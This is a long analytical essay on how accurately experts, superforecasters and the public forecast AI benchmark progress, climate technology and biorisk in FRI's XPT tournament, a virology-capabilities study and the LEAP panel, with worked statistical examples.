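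Slow-moving quantities are a different case, because forecasters can do well on them in absolute terms. Tetlock's research on borders and nuclear weapons, an earlier version of which was titled *Long range subjective probability* (2016), deliberately used variables that seldom change and whose causes are known, to give forecasters "a sporting chance" of persuading sceptics that some long-range political forecasts are possible. But when a quantity seldom changes, its latest value is already a good forecast. To improve on it, a person has to know which of the few changes will happen and roughly when.

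The no-change rule did much worse on the AI questions. When the tournament's forecasting ended in October 2022, the best score on MATH was Minerva's 50.3%. Metaculus accepted a score of 94.8% for the end of 2024, so the rule would have missed by 44.5 percentage points. The AI experts' median forecast of about 80% missed by about 15. The rule's good overall performance must have come from other subjects, and it would have done worse in a tournament with more questions about AI benchmarks.

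Trend extrapolation is a harder standard because it allows for growth, but people don't always use it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists failure to extrapolate as one likely reason a later median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

### What the median added

Combining many people's forecasts improved accuracy far more than picking the most accurate group would have. When FRI took the median forecast on each question, accuracy improved by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, which on a bell curve is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. That gain is more than five times the gap between the best and worst participant groups.

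How much a median helps depends on whether people err in different directions. Suppose an item's true price is $7.50 and five people forecast $3, $4, $6, $9 and $13. Their average error is $3.30, but the median forecast of $6 is only $1.50 off, because some forecasts were too low and others too high. If the five had instead forecast $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6, their average error and the median's error would both be $3.50, because every forecast was too low and no errors could cancel.

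Most participants underestimated the benchmark results, so the median forecast was also too low. Taking the median can therefore greatly improve accuracy across the 38 questions without correcting the forecasts of AI progress.

FRI found only weak evidence that even the combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. If the median forecast was about one standard deviation better than a typical participant's but only doubtfully better than the no-change rule, that rule must also have been well ahead of the typical participant. After months of debate, the collective forecast of 169 capable people was roughly as accurate on these questions as a simple projection.

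That doesn't mean a planner could have replaced the panel with a rule in 2022, since nobody knew then which quantities would stay on trend. The rules also provide no reasons and include no estimate of how likely a departure from the trend is. But neither group clearly beat a straight-line projection, so matching the other group's accuracy is a modest achievement.

### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

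Two climate questions help explain how the AI experts could do better than superforecasters while experts as a whole did not. One was about the cost of green hydrogen, which is made by using renewable electricity to split water. The other was about how much carbon dioxide direct air capture plants would filter out of ordinary air in a year.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
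|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. The experts' hydrogen forecast was $4 too low, and the superforecasters' was $3 too low. For direct air capture, the experts forecast 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters forecast 32 times.

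The experts had also expected faster progress than superforecasters on the AI questions. This tendency made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where large advances occurred, and less accurate on climate technology, where they didn't. The two results look like the earlier example of forecasters A and B, in which the person who expects more change is more accurate when many events happen and less accurate when few do.

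However, the tournament's 32 AI experts and nine climate experts were mostly different people, so the pattern cannot be a habit of one group. Specialists in both fields may be drawn to technologies they already expect to succeed, or may pay more attention to what companies announce. Announcements would have been a poor guide in green hydrogen. Developers announced 2.8 gigawatts of new electrolysers, the machines that split water, for 2022 and completed only 0.62 gigawatts on time. For 2023 they announced 7.1 gigawatts and completed about 0.92. Someone who took the announcements at face value would have expected a much larger industry, and probably lower costs, than someone who assumed that big engineering projects run late. It is only a guess that the tournament's climate experts reasoned this way.

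An AI developer can release a better model as soon as it has trained one, and the benchmark score follows within days. Capturing a million tonnes of carbon dioxide requires financing and building the plants first. A specialist can therefore be right that a technology works but wrong about how much of it will exist in two years. This is a reason to expect optimism to reduce specialists' accuracy more on questions about deployment than on benchmark scores, though two climate questions are too few to establish it.

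The hydrogen result is also less certain than it appears in the table. The midpoint between the two forecasts was $4 per kilogram, so the experts' median would have been closer for any actual cost below that. Project Drawdown, an organisation that assesses ways of cutting emissions, estimates that green hydrogen costs between $3 and $4 per kilogram. On that estimate, the experts were nearly right and the superforecasters were slightly too pessimistic. Such estimates depend on assumptions about electricity prices and how many hours a year the equipment runs, so the forecasts may have been reasonable under one method of costing and poor under another. FRI had to use the figure that fitted its own question.

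Direct air capture doesn't have this problem, because the experts' median would have been closer only if the actual amount had been more than 46 times higher, above 0.46 million tonnes. How much worse the experts did still depends on the measure. Their error was almost twice the superforecasters' in tonnes, but only about 18% larger on a logarithmic scale, which measures how many times too high the forecasts were.

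If climate experts dropped out of the tournament at the same rate as other experts, only four or five of the nine remained at the end, so one unusual forecast could have moved their median even more easily than it could have moved the AI experts' median.

### How the AI lead disappears in the average

A clear lead on a few questions has little effect on an average over 38. As a simplified example, suppose each question counts equally and the experts were half a standard deviation better on the four AI questions, half a standard deviation worse on the two climate questions and level on the other 32. Their overall lead would be

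(4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5) / 38 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations

No test could distinguish this from zero with so few questions. The four AI questions alone could produce an overall lead of 0.18 only if the experts led by 1.7 standard deviations on each, nearly the distance between the median participant and the public. FRI's actual average may have given AI more weight than this, because AI experts were the largest group of specialists and the set included other measures of AI progress. But the example shows that the headline result and the AI result can both be correct.

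These data give no reason to prefer a superforecaster to a specialist as a general adviser on global threats. But someone who only wants to know next year's benchmark scores should give the four AI results more weight than the average, while remembering that those four were closely related.

### How small a difference 38 questions can show

A result that isn't statistically significant does not establish that two groups are equally good. Suppose the difference between the groups' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1. With 38 independent questions, the uncertainty in the average difference (its standard error) is

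1 / √38 ≈ 0.16

An observed difference of 0.18 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.50. The groups could be equally accurate, or one could be half a standard deviation better, which most people would consider substantial. For a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, that difference would have to be about 0.45 or larger. Detecting a difference of 0.18 as reliably would require about 240 independent questions.

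The real uncertainty is probably greater, because several of the 38 questions depended on the same developments. If they carried only as much information as 15 independent questions, the true difference would have to be about 0.7 to have that 80% chance. These calculations are only a rough guide because they depend on an assumed spread between questions. Other forecasting studies have had the same problem. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the developers of one AI forecasting system tested it on 64 prediction-market questions and concluded that these were too few to distinguish its accuracy statistically from the market's.

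The public's deficit of 1.82 standard deviations is far outside this range of uncertainty, so the tournament could show that superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than educated members of the public. It could probably also have detected a very large gap between superforecasters and experts. But it might easily have missed an advantage of about 10%, the size Leech and Yagudin thought plausible for the best forecasters.

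### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

To test whether short-run accuracy indicates whose long-run estimates deserve trust, FRI divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The more accurate groups did not give consistently higher or lower estimates. The correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

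Given the equal overall accuracy, sceptics can't dismiss people who fear AI as generally worse forecasters. The benchmark results also don't prove that worried people are better at predicting the future. The most and least worried participants had made similar near-term forecasts in any case.

There may be a real connection between skill and beliefs about risk even if the observed correlation is near zero, because a short record measures skill poorly. If only a quarter of the variation in people's accuracy scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, the observed correlation would be the true one multiplied by the square root of a quarter, which is one half. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.15. The reported dropout rates would leave roughly 110 participants, and with that many, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so a study like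 this could easily miss the connection.

Forecasting skill may also not transfer from one subject to another. Someone can be good at forecasting next year's energy prices without having any special insight into whether a machine far more capable than humans would be dangerous. Using only the AI questions would make the test more relevant, but would leave only a few related outcomes on which to rank people.

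The next large set of answers is due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did, but if he does not, the superforecasters' probability will have been only about 1.09 times the experts'. Questions on the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured from air also have 2030 versions, and the answers will show whether the forecasters were wrong about the technologies or only expected progress too soon. Other questions will do little to separate the groups. For example, both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. FRI also plans to use these forecasts, made up to eight years ahead, to check whether the people who were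 accurate about 2024 are still accurate about 2030, and whether those who do well over the longer period hold different views on existential risk.

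## Virology troubleshooting: a forecast already overtaken

The XPT's benchmark questions took about two years to resolve. In the winter of 2024–25, FRI asked about an AI milestone that the median participant did not expect until after 2030, but a language model reached it within months.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. FRI collected the forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The study was mainly about danger rather than AI progress. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which language models had become more capable, and forecast when such capabilities would arrive.

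### A test of practical knowledge

One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well people or AI systems can work out why a laboratory procedure has failed. In a typical question, the test-taker reads what someone did and what went wrong, then identifies the likely cause. Its creators worked with virologists and looked for practical knowledge that people pick up from colleagues and can't find with a web search.

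A question can include more than one true statement, which makes guessing much harder. If a question lists five statements and gives credit only for marking exactly the true ones, there are 31 possible answers, not counting a blank, and a guesser succeeds about 3% of the time. A score of 22% on such a test is far above chance, although it would be slightly below chance on a four-option test like MMLU.

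Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says they could use the internet.

FRI's question set a higher threshold than the average virologist. A chart in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* shows when participants expected AI to outperform "the top-performing team out of five teams of virologists." Members of a team can pool what they know. If three virologists each know the answers to 22% of the questions, and their knowledge is independent, at least one of them knows the answer to

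1 − 0.78³ ≈ 53%

of the questions. Real colleagues know many of the same things and may not recognise which of them is right, so they would gain less than this. But choosing the best of five teams raises the threshold again. A forecaster could reasonably have expected AI to pass the average virologist well before it matched the best team.

### An answer within months

The median participant expected AI to match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. Most of the experts thought the capabilities in the survey would arrive between 2030 and 2040. FRI then worked with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit that had helped create the test, to measure how well teams of virologists do. They found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the best team. o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the average virologist's score.

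Williams and colleagues ran this comparison because of what the survey had found, so the forecasters apparently had no team score to consult. They had to estimate both how well the virologists would do and how quickly AI would improve. A forecaster who overestimated the virologists would have given too late a date even after predicting AI progress perfectly.

FRI describes the threshold both as matching the team and as outperforming it, and a tie would meet only the first description. This difference is unlikely to make the forecasts accurate, because a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded all expert human scores on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge in April 2026.

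The virology milestone was also only one of several. FRI thinks AI had probably reached a second one, on long written answers about biological risk, but the others may still arrive about when participants expected. The virology milestone also may not have been chosen at random. SecureBio's Seth Donoughe, who co-wrote the study, was testing AI systems on the VCT while the survey ran. If he helped to choose the questions, the organisers may have had some reason to expect that the result would surprise participants.

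The study does not show that either group was closer. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, its announcement of the study, FRI describes both groups as expecting the capabilities no earlier than 2030, and its summaries give no separate median dates. Separate dates might not tell us much anyway. Suppose one group's median was six years away and the other's was ten, and both thought the milestone equally likely to arrive in any month until it did. The chance each gave to its arrival within four months, a third of a year, would be

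1 − 2^(−(1/3)/6) ≈ 3.8% and 1 − 2^(−(1/3)/10) ≈ 2.3%

The first group would have given the outcome only about 1.7 times the probability that the second did. The XPT's three benchmark questions and its Olympiad question each provide stronger evidence than this.

### Wrong about the present or about the future

Forecasting when AI will reach a score requires knowing the current score and how fast it is rising. Most participants probably had the current score wrong. According to Chow, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% in its June 2024 version and 33.6% in its October 2024 version. Both versions already scored above the average virologist before the survey began.

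TIME reports that participants were unaware of Donoughe's tests. But the test's creators had sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication, and Elon Musk's xAI acknowledged the work in a risk-management document published in February 2025. Some company employees could therefore have known how well the models did while the biologists in the survey had to guess. The entrant in Steinhardt's contest who knew GPT-4's MMLU result in advance had the same kind of advantage.

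A hypothetical example shows how the two errors combine. Suppose the best team scores 43% and a participant makes a forecast in January 2025.

| Believed current AI score | Expected gain per year | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 points | August 2030 |
| 34% | 5 points | Late 2026 |
| 15% | 20 points | Mid-2026 |
| 34% | 20 points | Mid-2025 |

Correcting either error brings the forecast forward by about four years. Separating the real participants' errors in this way would require knowing what scores they believed AI was getting. But a forecaster who knew that a model had scored 34% would have predicted 43% in 2031 only if they expected gains of about 1.5 points a year, whereas Claude had gained 6.7 points in four months. Ignorance of the current scores therefore seems likely to explain much of the error, unless participants thought the best team would score far higher than 43%.

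The rate of 20 points a year in the example comes from those two Claude scores. At that rate, the score would have reached 43.7% six months later, in April 2025, almost exactly matching o3's. The close match is partly luck, since the models come from different companies and the line runs through only two points. Still, a forecaster with those two test results, which were not yet public, could have made a good forecast without foreseeing a breakthrough.

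A longer record of model performance appeared after the survey. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only VCT questions more than quadrupled over those 29 months. Participants might have given much earlier dates if they had seen this trend.

The earlier contests include both kinds of error. Hypermind's forecasters knew the current record on MATH but misjudged how much it would change, while the XPT's forecasts of training costs for 2024 started from an out-of-date figure. Organisers can correct mistakes about the present by giving everyone the latest figures, but this won't help forecasters who already know them and still expect too little change.

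To tell the two apart, a survey could ask participants for the current score before asking about the future. It could also give that score to a random half of them. If that half forecast much earlier dates than the rest, missing information would be the main cause. If the dates were about the same, the problem would be what participants expected AI to do next.

### Experts on the wrong half of the question

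FRI recruited its experts from leading molecular-biology laboratories, a research consortium, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. More than three-quarters had doctorates. They were well placed to judge how difficult the test would be for virologists, but the date they were forecasting also depended on how good language models were.

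The workshop participants presumably knew something about AI, but FRI had not recruited anyone for expertise in it. It invited the superforecasters for their records in geopolitical tournaments. The biologists' expertise covered the danger from a pathogen but largely not AI's progress on a test. The result therefore doesn't show that AI experts forecast badly, even though FRI's summary says that "experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities."

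AI researchers might have done better, because they knew how quickly models were improving on other benchmarks. But they would not have known the virology scores either, unless they worked at a company that had received the results. A useful panel for this question would have had biologists estimate the human score and AI researchers estimate the models' score.

### Whether the risk forecasts changed

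The mistake about AI also affected the study's main result. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists. The superforecasters' answers were similar. FRI asked participants to imagine that AI had achieved the result in the first three months of 2026. If *p* is the chance that the condition holds by then and *r* is the risk if it does not, a consistent forecaster who gives these figures must believe that

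0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, *p* can't be more than 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. This is only a rough guide to what the group believed, because the two medians may come from different people. But someone who held both median views and then learned about o3 should have raised their overall estimate to about 1.5%.

Some of that increase may reflect the dangers of faster AI progress in general rather than the danger of better laboratory advice. People who thought the milestone was years away would have taken its early arrival as a sign that AI was advancing faster across the board.

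FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted, but it does not appear to have published the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) provides the closest evidence. It surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, starting after o3's result was public. The respondents' median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

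If the first panel's reasoning was typical, the second panel's estimate should have been much higher. Some participants may not have heard about o3's score. Others may have thought that the new protections OpenAI added when it released o3 had reduced the danger. The experts in the first study had expected AI safeguards, combined with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, to bring the risk back to 0.4%. People may also overestimate how much a piece of news will change their minds. We can't tell from the two panels' medians which of these explanations is right.

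The second panel revised its forecasts after learning that AI had given novices no measurable benefit in a laboratory trial. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### What a test score leaves out

Doubts about what the VCT measures affect how worrying the score is, but they do not excuse the forecasts, which were about the score itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results on the text-only questions, describes the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a whole project. The person who writes a test question has already noticed the problem and chosen the details that matter, whereas a beginner in a laboratory might miss the problem, describe it badly or follow good advice incorrectly.

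A model that scores 43.8% gets more than half of the questions wrong. An experienced virologist might recognise a bad suggestion, while a beginner could waste weeks on it. But a user can ask a model follow-up questions and return with new results, which a single test question does not allow. The score could therefore overstate or understate how helpful the model would be, depending on who is using it.

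The virologists' average score of 22.1% does not measure how often they solve problems in their own laboratories. The test's questions are intentionally very difficult, and working scientists can run another experiment or ask a colleague who has seen the same fault. Outscoring virologists on the test is a real achievement for a language model, but the test compares only written answers.

SecureBio also gives models tasks to carry out, which is closer to practical work than answering questions. GPT-5.5's results on those tasks in April 2026 were strong but less conclusive than its results on the knowledge tests. OpenAI had switched off the filter on biological content for the evaluation, so ordinary users might not have received the same answers.

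## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how fast AI will improve. FRI runs a new survey, which it calls a wave, about once a month and plans to do so for at least three years. Many of the questions won't be settled until 2027 or 2030, but AI has already surpassed a few of the forecasts.

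### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one survey by November 2025. They were 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists (41 of them professors), 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it invited highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models and staff of prominent think tanks. McCluskey complained that he noticed nobody in the XPT with substantial expertise in machine learning, and it would be hard to make that complaint about this panel.

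People who accept an invitation may still differ from those who decline. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by weighting the answers, so that if a group supplies twice its share, each member counts for about half as much. The weighted and unweighted results were nearly the same, which suggests that the extra effective altruists had little effect on the results. This is less reassuring about the laboratories, because weighting cannot recover the opinions of employees who declined, some of whom may know about models that the public has not seen.

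FRI also gives the four fields equal weight, so economists and policy staff make up half of the expert view even on a question about programming scores. This weighting seems to have mattered little so far. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of fields, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences.

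FRI found the superforecasters through the company Good Judgment. It invited 67, and 60 took part. The public sample has about 1,400 people, mostly engaged participants from FRI's earlier studies. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Nearly all the superforecasters therefore answered that survey, compared with about four-fifths of the experts.

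The superforecasters also spent more time on each survey, a median of 90 minutes compared with 44 for the experts, although FRI paid the experts twice as much. That works out to about $227 an hour for the median expert and $56 for the median superforecaster. If the superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, the extra time may be part of the reason.

### Baselines and scoring

Each wave has five or six questions. When the answer is a number, participants usually give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. They also write down their reasons. Unlike in the XPT, everyone answers all or nearly all the questions, so each question gets far more expert answers than the handful that some XPT questions received. The panel also lacks the XPT's teams and debates, so the groups remain more independent of each other.

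FRI shows participants the latest value and recent history of the quantity they are forecasting, where these exist. This should prevent errors like those in the XPT's training-cost forecasts, which started from an outdated figure. But a wrong figure can mislead every participant. One question in 2025 asked about the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI. Participants saw a baseline of 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the baseline participants saw, but about four times the revised midpoint.

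LEAP pays prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. A common rule of this kind for quantiles charges

*a*(*x* − *q*) if the outcome *x* is above the forecast *q*, and (1 − *a*)(*q* − *x*) if it is below,

where *a* is the quantile's level, such as 0.75. Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 33%. A forecaster whose three quantiles were 8, 14 and 25 pays 6.25 + 9.5 + 6 = 21.75 points. Another, who gave 10, 20 and 40, pays 5.75 + 6.5 + 1.75 = 14. The second forecaster's median was also too low, but a 75% quantile that is too low costs three times as much per point as one that is too high. Under this rule, a group can expect too little progress and still limit its losses by admitting that progress might be fast.

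FRI plans to identify the most accurate people in each group and see what they predict for the more distant future. It has already tried this with the public sample, using 832 people's accuracy on 24 unrelated short-term questions. The more accurate half gave answers statistically indistinguishable from the other half's on 50% of the AI forecasts, expected less progress on 28%, and expected more on 22%. As in the XPT, accuracy on short-term questions was not associated with expecting either faster or slower AI progress.

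### Mostly the same forecasts

Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three waves, in the summer and autumn of 2025. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly means more AI progress. The groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of these forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%.

These percentages match 47, 18 and 3 forecasts out of 68, the total the study uses in another comparison. But each date and each quantile counts as a separate forecast, so the 68 come from far fewer questions. At least six of the 18 cases in which superforecasters expected less progress come from one question about self-driving cars. All three cases in which they expected more are forecasts for 2040 from one question about medicines. Experts did tend to expect more progress in these data, but the evidence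 comes from a small number of topics.

Experts were only slightly more inclined than superforecasters to expect more progress. In randomly chosen pairs of one expert and one superforecaster, the expert would expect more progress about 55% of the time, ignoring ties. On self-driving cars, the figure was about 68%. These cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. For 2030, the median expert forecast 20%, the median member of the public 12% and the median superforecaster 8%. If the share doubled every year, it would reach about 17% by the end of 2030, and one expert wrote that Waymo, the leading operator, was more than doubling each year.

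In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares self-driving cars to a battery that is charging up but will discharge slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another. He thought even 7% by 2027 was a lot. His argument is about the pace of deployment, since he expected the cars to spread nearly everywhere eventually. The question on medicines was also about deployment, but superforecasters forecast that drugs discovered with AI would make up 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts forecast 25%. So a general belief that companies adopt technology slowly cannot explain both answers.

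The spread of forecasts within each group was much wider than the gap between the groups' medians. On self-driving cars, the middle half of the experts gave forecasts for 2030 between 10% and 40%, and the middle half of the superforecasters between 3% and 25%, so at least a quarter of the superforecasters gave a higher forecast than the median expert.

The fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, produced similar results, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One question was about the total capacity of hyperscale data centres, defined in the survey as those with 100 megawatts of capacity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put the world total at 36 gigawatts in 2024.

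| | Forecast for the end of 2030 | Growth a year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 92 gigawatts | 17% |
| Superforecasters | 86 gigawatts | 16% |
| Public | 83 gigawatts | 15% |

The difference between experts and superforecasters was not statistically significant, and all three medians were inside the IEA's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. Because the medians are so close, the result in 2030 is unlikely to show much about which group understands the industry better. The forecasters' written reasons differed more than their numbers. Some thought the building boom was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without requiring more staff.

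The public isn't always the most cautious group. FRI asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median answer was 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

### A programming score nearly five years early

The same wave included a question about the best score an AI model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Since the question is about the highest score, the answer for 2026 can't be lower than that, even if models do worse on later sets. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

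The Forecasting Research Institute's summary omits the superforecasters' median forecast, so the comparison with experts is incomplete. The institute reports that the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, much more than the median expert did, but this doesn't show whether the median superforecaster was above or below the median expert.

The test had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and the experts' 14% is about two. According to a note under the post, apparently from a reader, the best four models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and between them had solved three different problems, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved only two more than that total, so the note argues that overall AI capabilities had improved less than the jump in a single model's score suggests.

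This is a fair point about capabilities, but it makes the forecast look worse. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to score less than existing models had already achieved between them. Hypermind's forecasters had made the same mistake about MMLU in 2022. A single model can't necessarily do everything that four models can do between them, and each model's one correct answer may have been partly luck. Still, the three solved problems were evidence that more of the test was within reach than the record of one in 15 suggested.

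Luck could also have raised the new record. Suppose a model can solve 14% of such problems on average and every problem is equally hard. It would solve at least five out of 15 only about 5% of the time. But if developers test eight equally good models, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.952⁸ ≈ 33%

provided their results are independent. Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, which would reduce this chance. Even so, a question about the best score among many models on a small test calls for a higher forecast than a question about how good a typical leading model will be. A panelist who overlooked this would have answered too low even with a sound view of AI progress.

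Experts may also have forecast too little investment, although they could still be right. In 2025 the median expert predicted that Our World in Data, a website that collects global statistics, would report $260 billion of private investment in AI for 2030. Its figure for 2024 was $130 billion. Stanford's figure for 2025 was already $345 billion. Our World in Data may count or adjust the total differently, but unless Stanford's total is about a third too high, investment has already passed the 2030 forecast. Unlike a benchmark record, investment can fall. Several panelists expected a bubble to burst, and they will be right if the total is back to about $260 billion in 2030.

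### How long a task AI can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, not the time the model takes. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, and a model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If a model completes 95% of ten-minute tasks, 80% of 90-minute tasks and 50% of six-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is 90 minutes.

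LEAP's eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026) started from a record of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the record at the end of 2026 and for the year a model would succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks. The doubling times below follow from those medians.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
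|---|---|---|---|
| Record at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Doubling time up to then | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Year a model reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Doubling time after 2026 | 39 months | 20 months | 93 months |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts' median, with almost eight months left in the year. The experts' median will be right only if the record rises by about 10% in that time. Both groups' forecasts were probably too low. The year-end result will be a weak test of which group was closer, because their forecasts were only six minutes apart.

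An expert in LEAP's first wave wrote that METR's results implied a four- to tenfold increase every year. Even at the low end of that range, 1.5 hours would have grown to about 3.9 hours by the end of 2026, which is above the medians of 2026.

The long-range forecasts imply a much sharper slowdown. Both groups expected the horizon to double in about seven months during 2026. After that, the experts' medians imply that a doubling would take more than three years, and the superforecasters' medians imply about 20 months. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Some forecasters may have had reasons to expect slower progress on long tasks. The question's wording may also have led to later forecasts. It concerned tasks that take people "8 hours or more", which is a harder milestone if read strictly, because a model that succeeds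 on 80% of eight-hour tasks would probably succeed on fewer of the longer ones. These doubling times may not match any one panelist's views, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on this question, the reverse of the usual order. This is relevant to the criticism that generalists' forecasts stay too close to the present. Superforecasters also expected faster progress on the eighth wave's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which LEAP defines as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median superforecaster expected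 this agreement in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

Both groups' median years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall chance of AGI by those years is below 50%. The experts' median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%, which implies about a 40% chance by their median year of 2050 (0.8 × 50%). Linear interpolation between their 50% and 75% quantiles (2050 and 2065) suggests that the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The three-year difference between the groups is very small compared with this uncertainty.

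Superforecasters also gave the higher median in the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, when FRI asked about the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters still agreed exactly on some other questions, including a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

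### How panelists have changed their minds

The reversals could mean that superforecasters now expect more from AI, or only that FRI has asked about different things. A question that FRI asked in both the first and eighth waves helps to separate these explanations. Participants forecast how much AI would have affected society by 2040, giving a probability for each level of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. FRI compared the average levels for people who answered both times.

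| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters' most common choice for the most likely level was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026, when 43% chose it. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

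Superforecasters therefore came to expect more from AI, and the change in questions cannot fully explain the reversals. The shift in expectations was modest, however. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Because many people moved in each direction, the averages hide considerable individual change.

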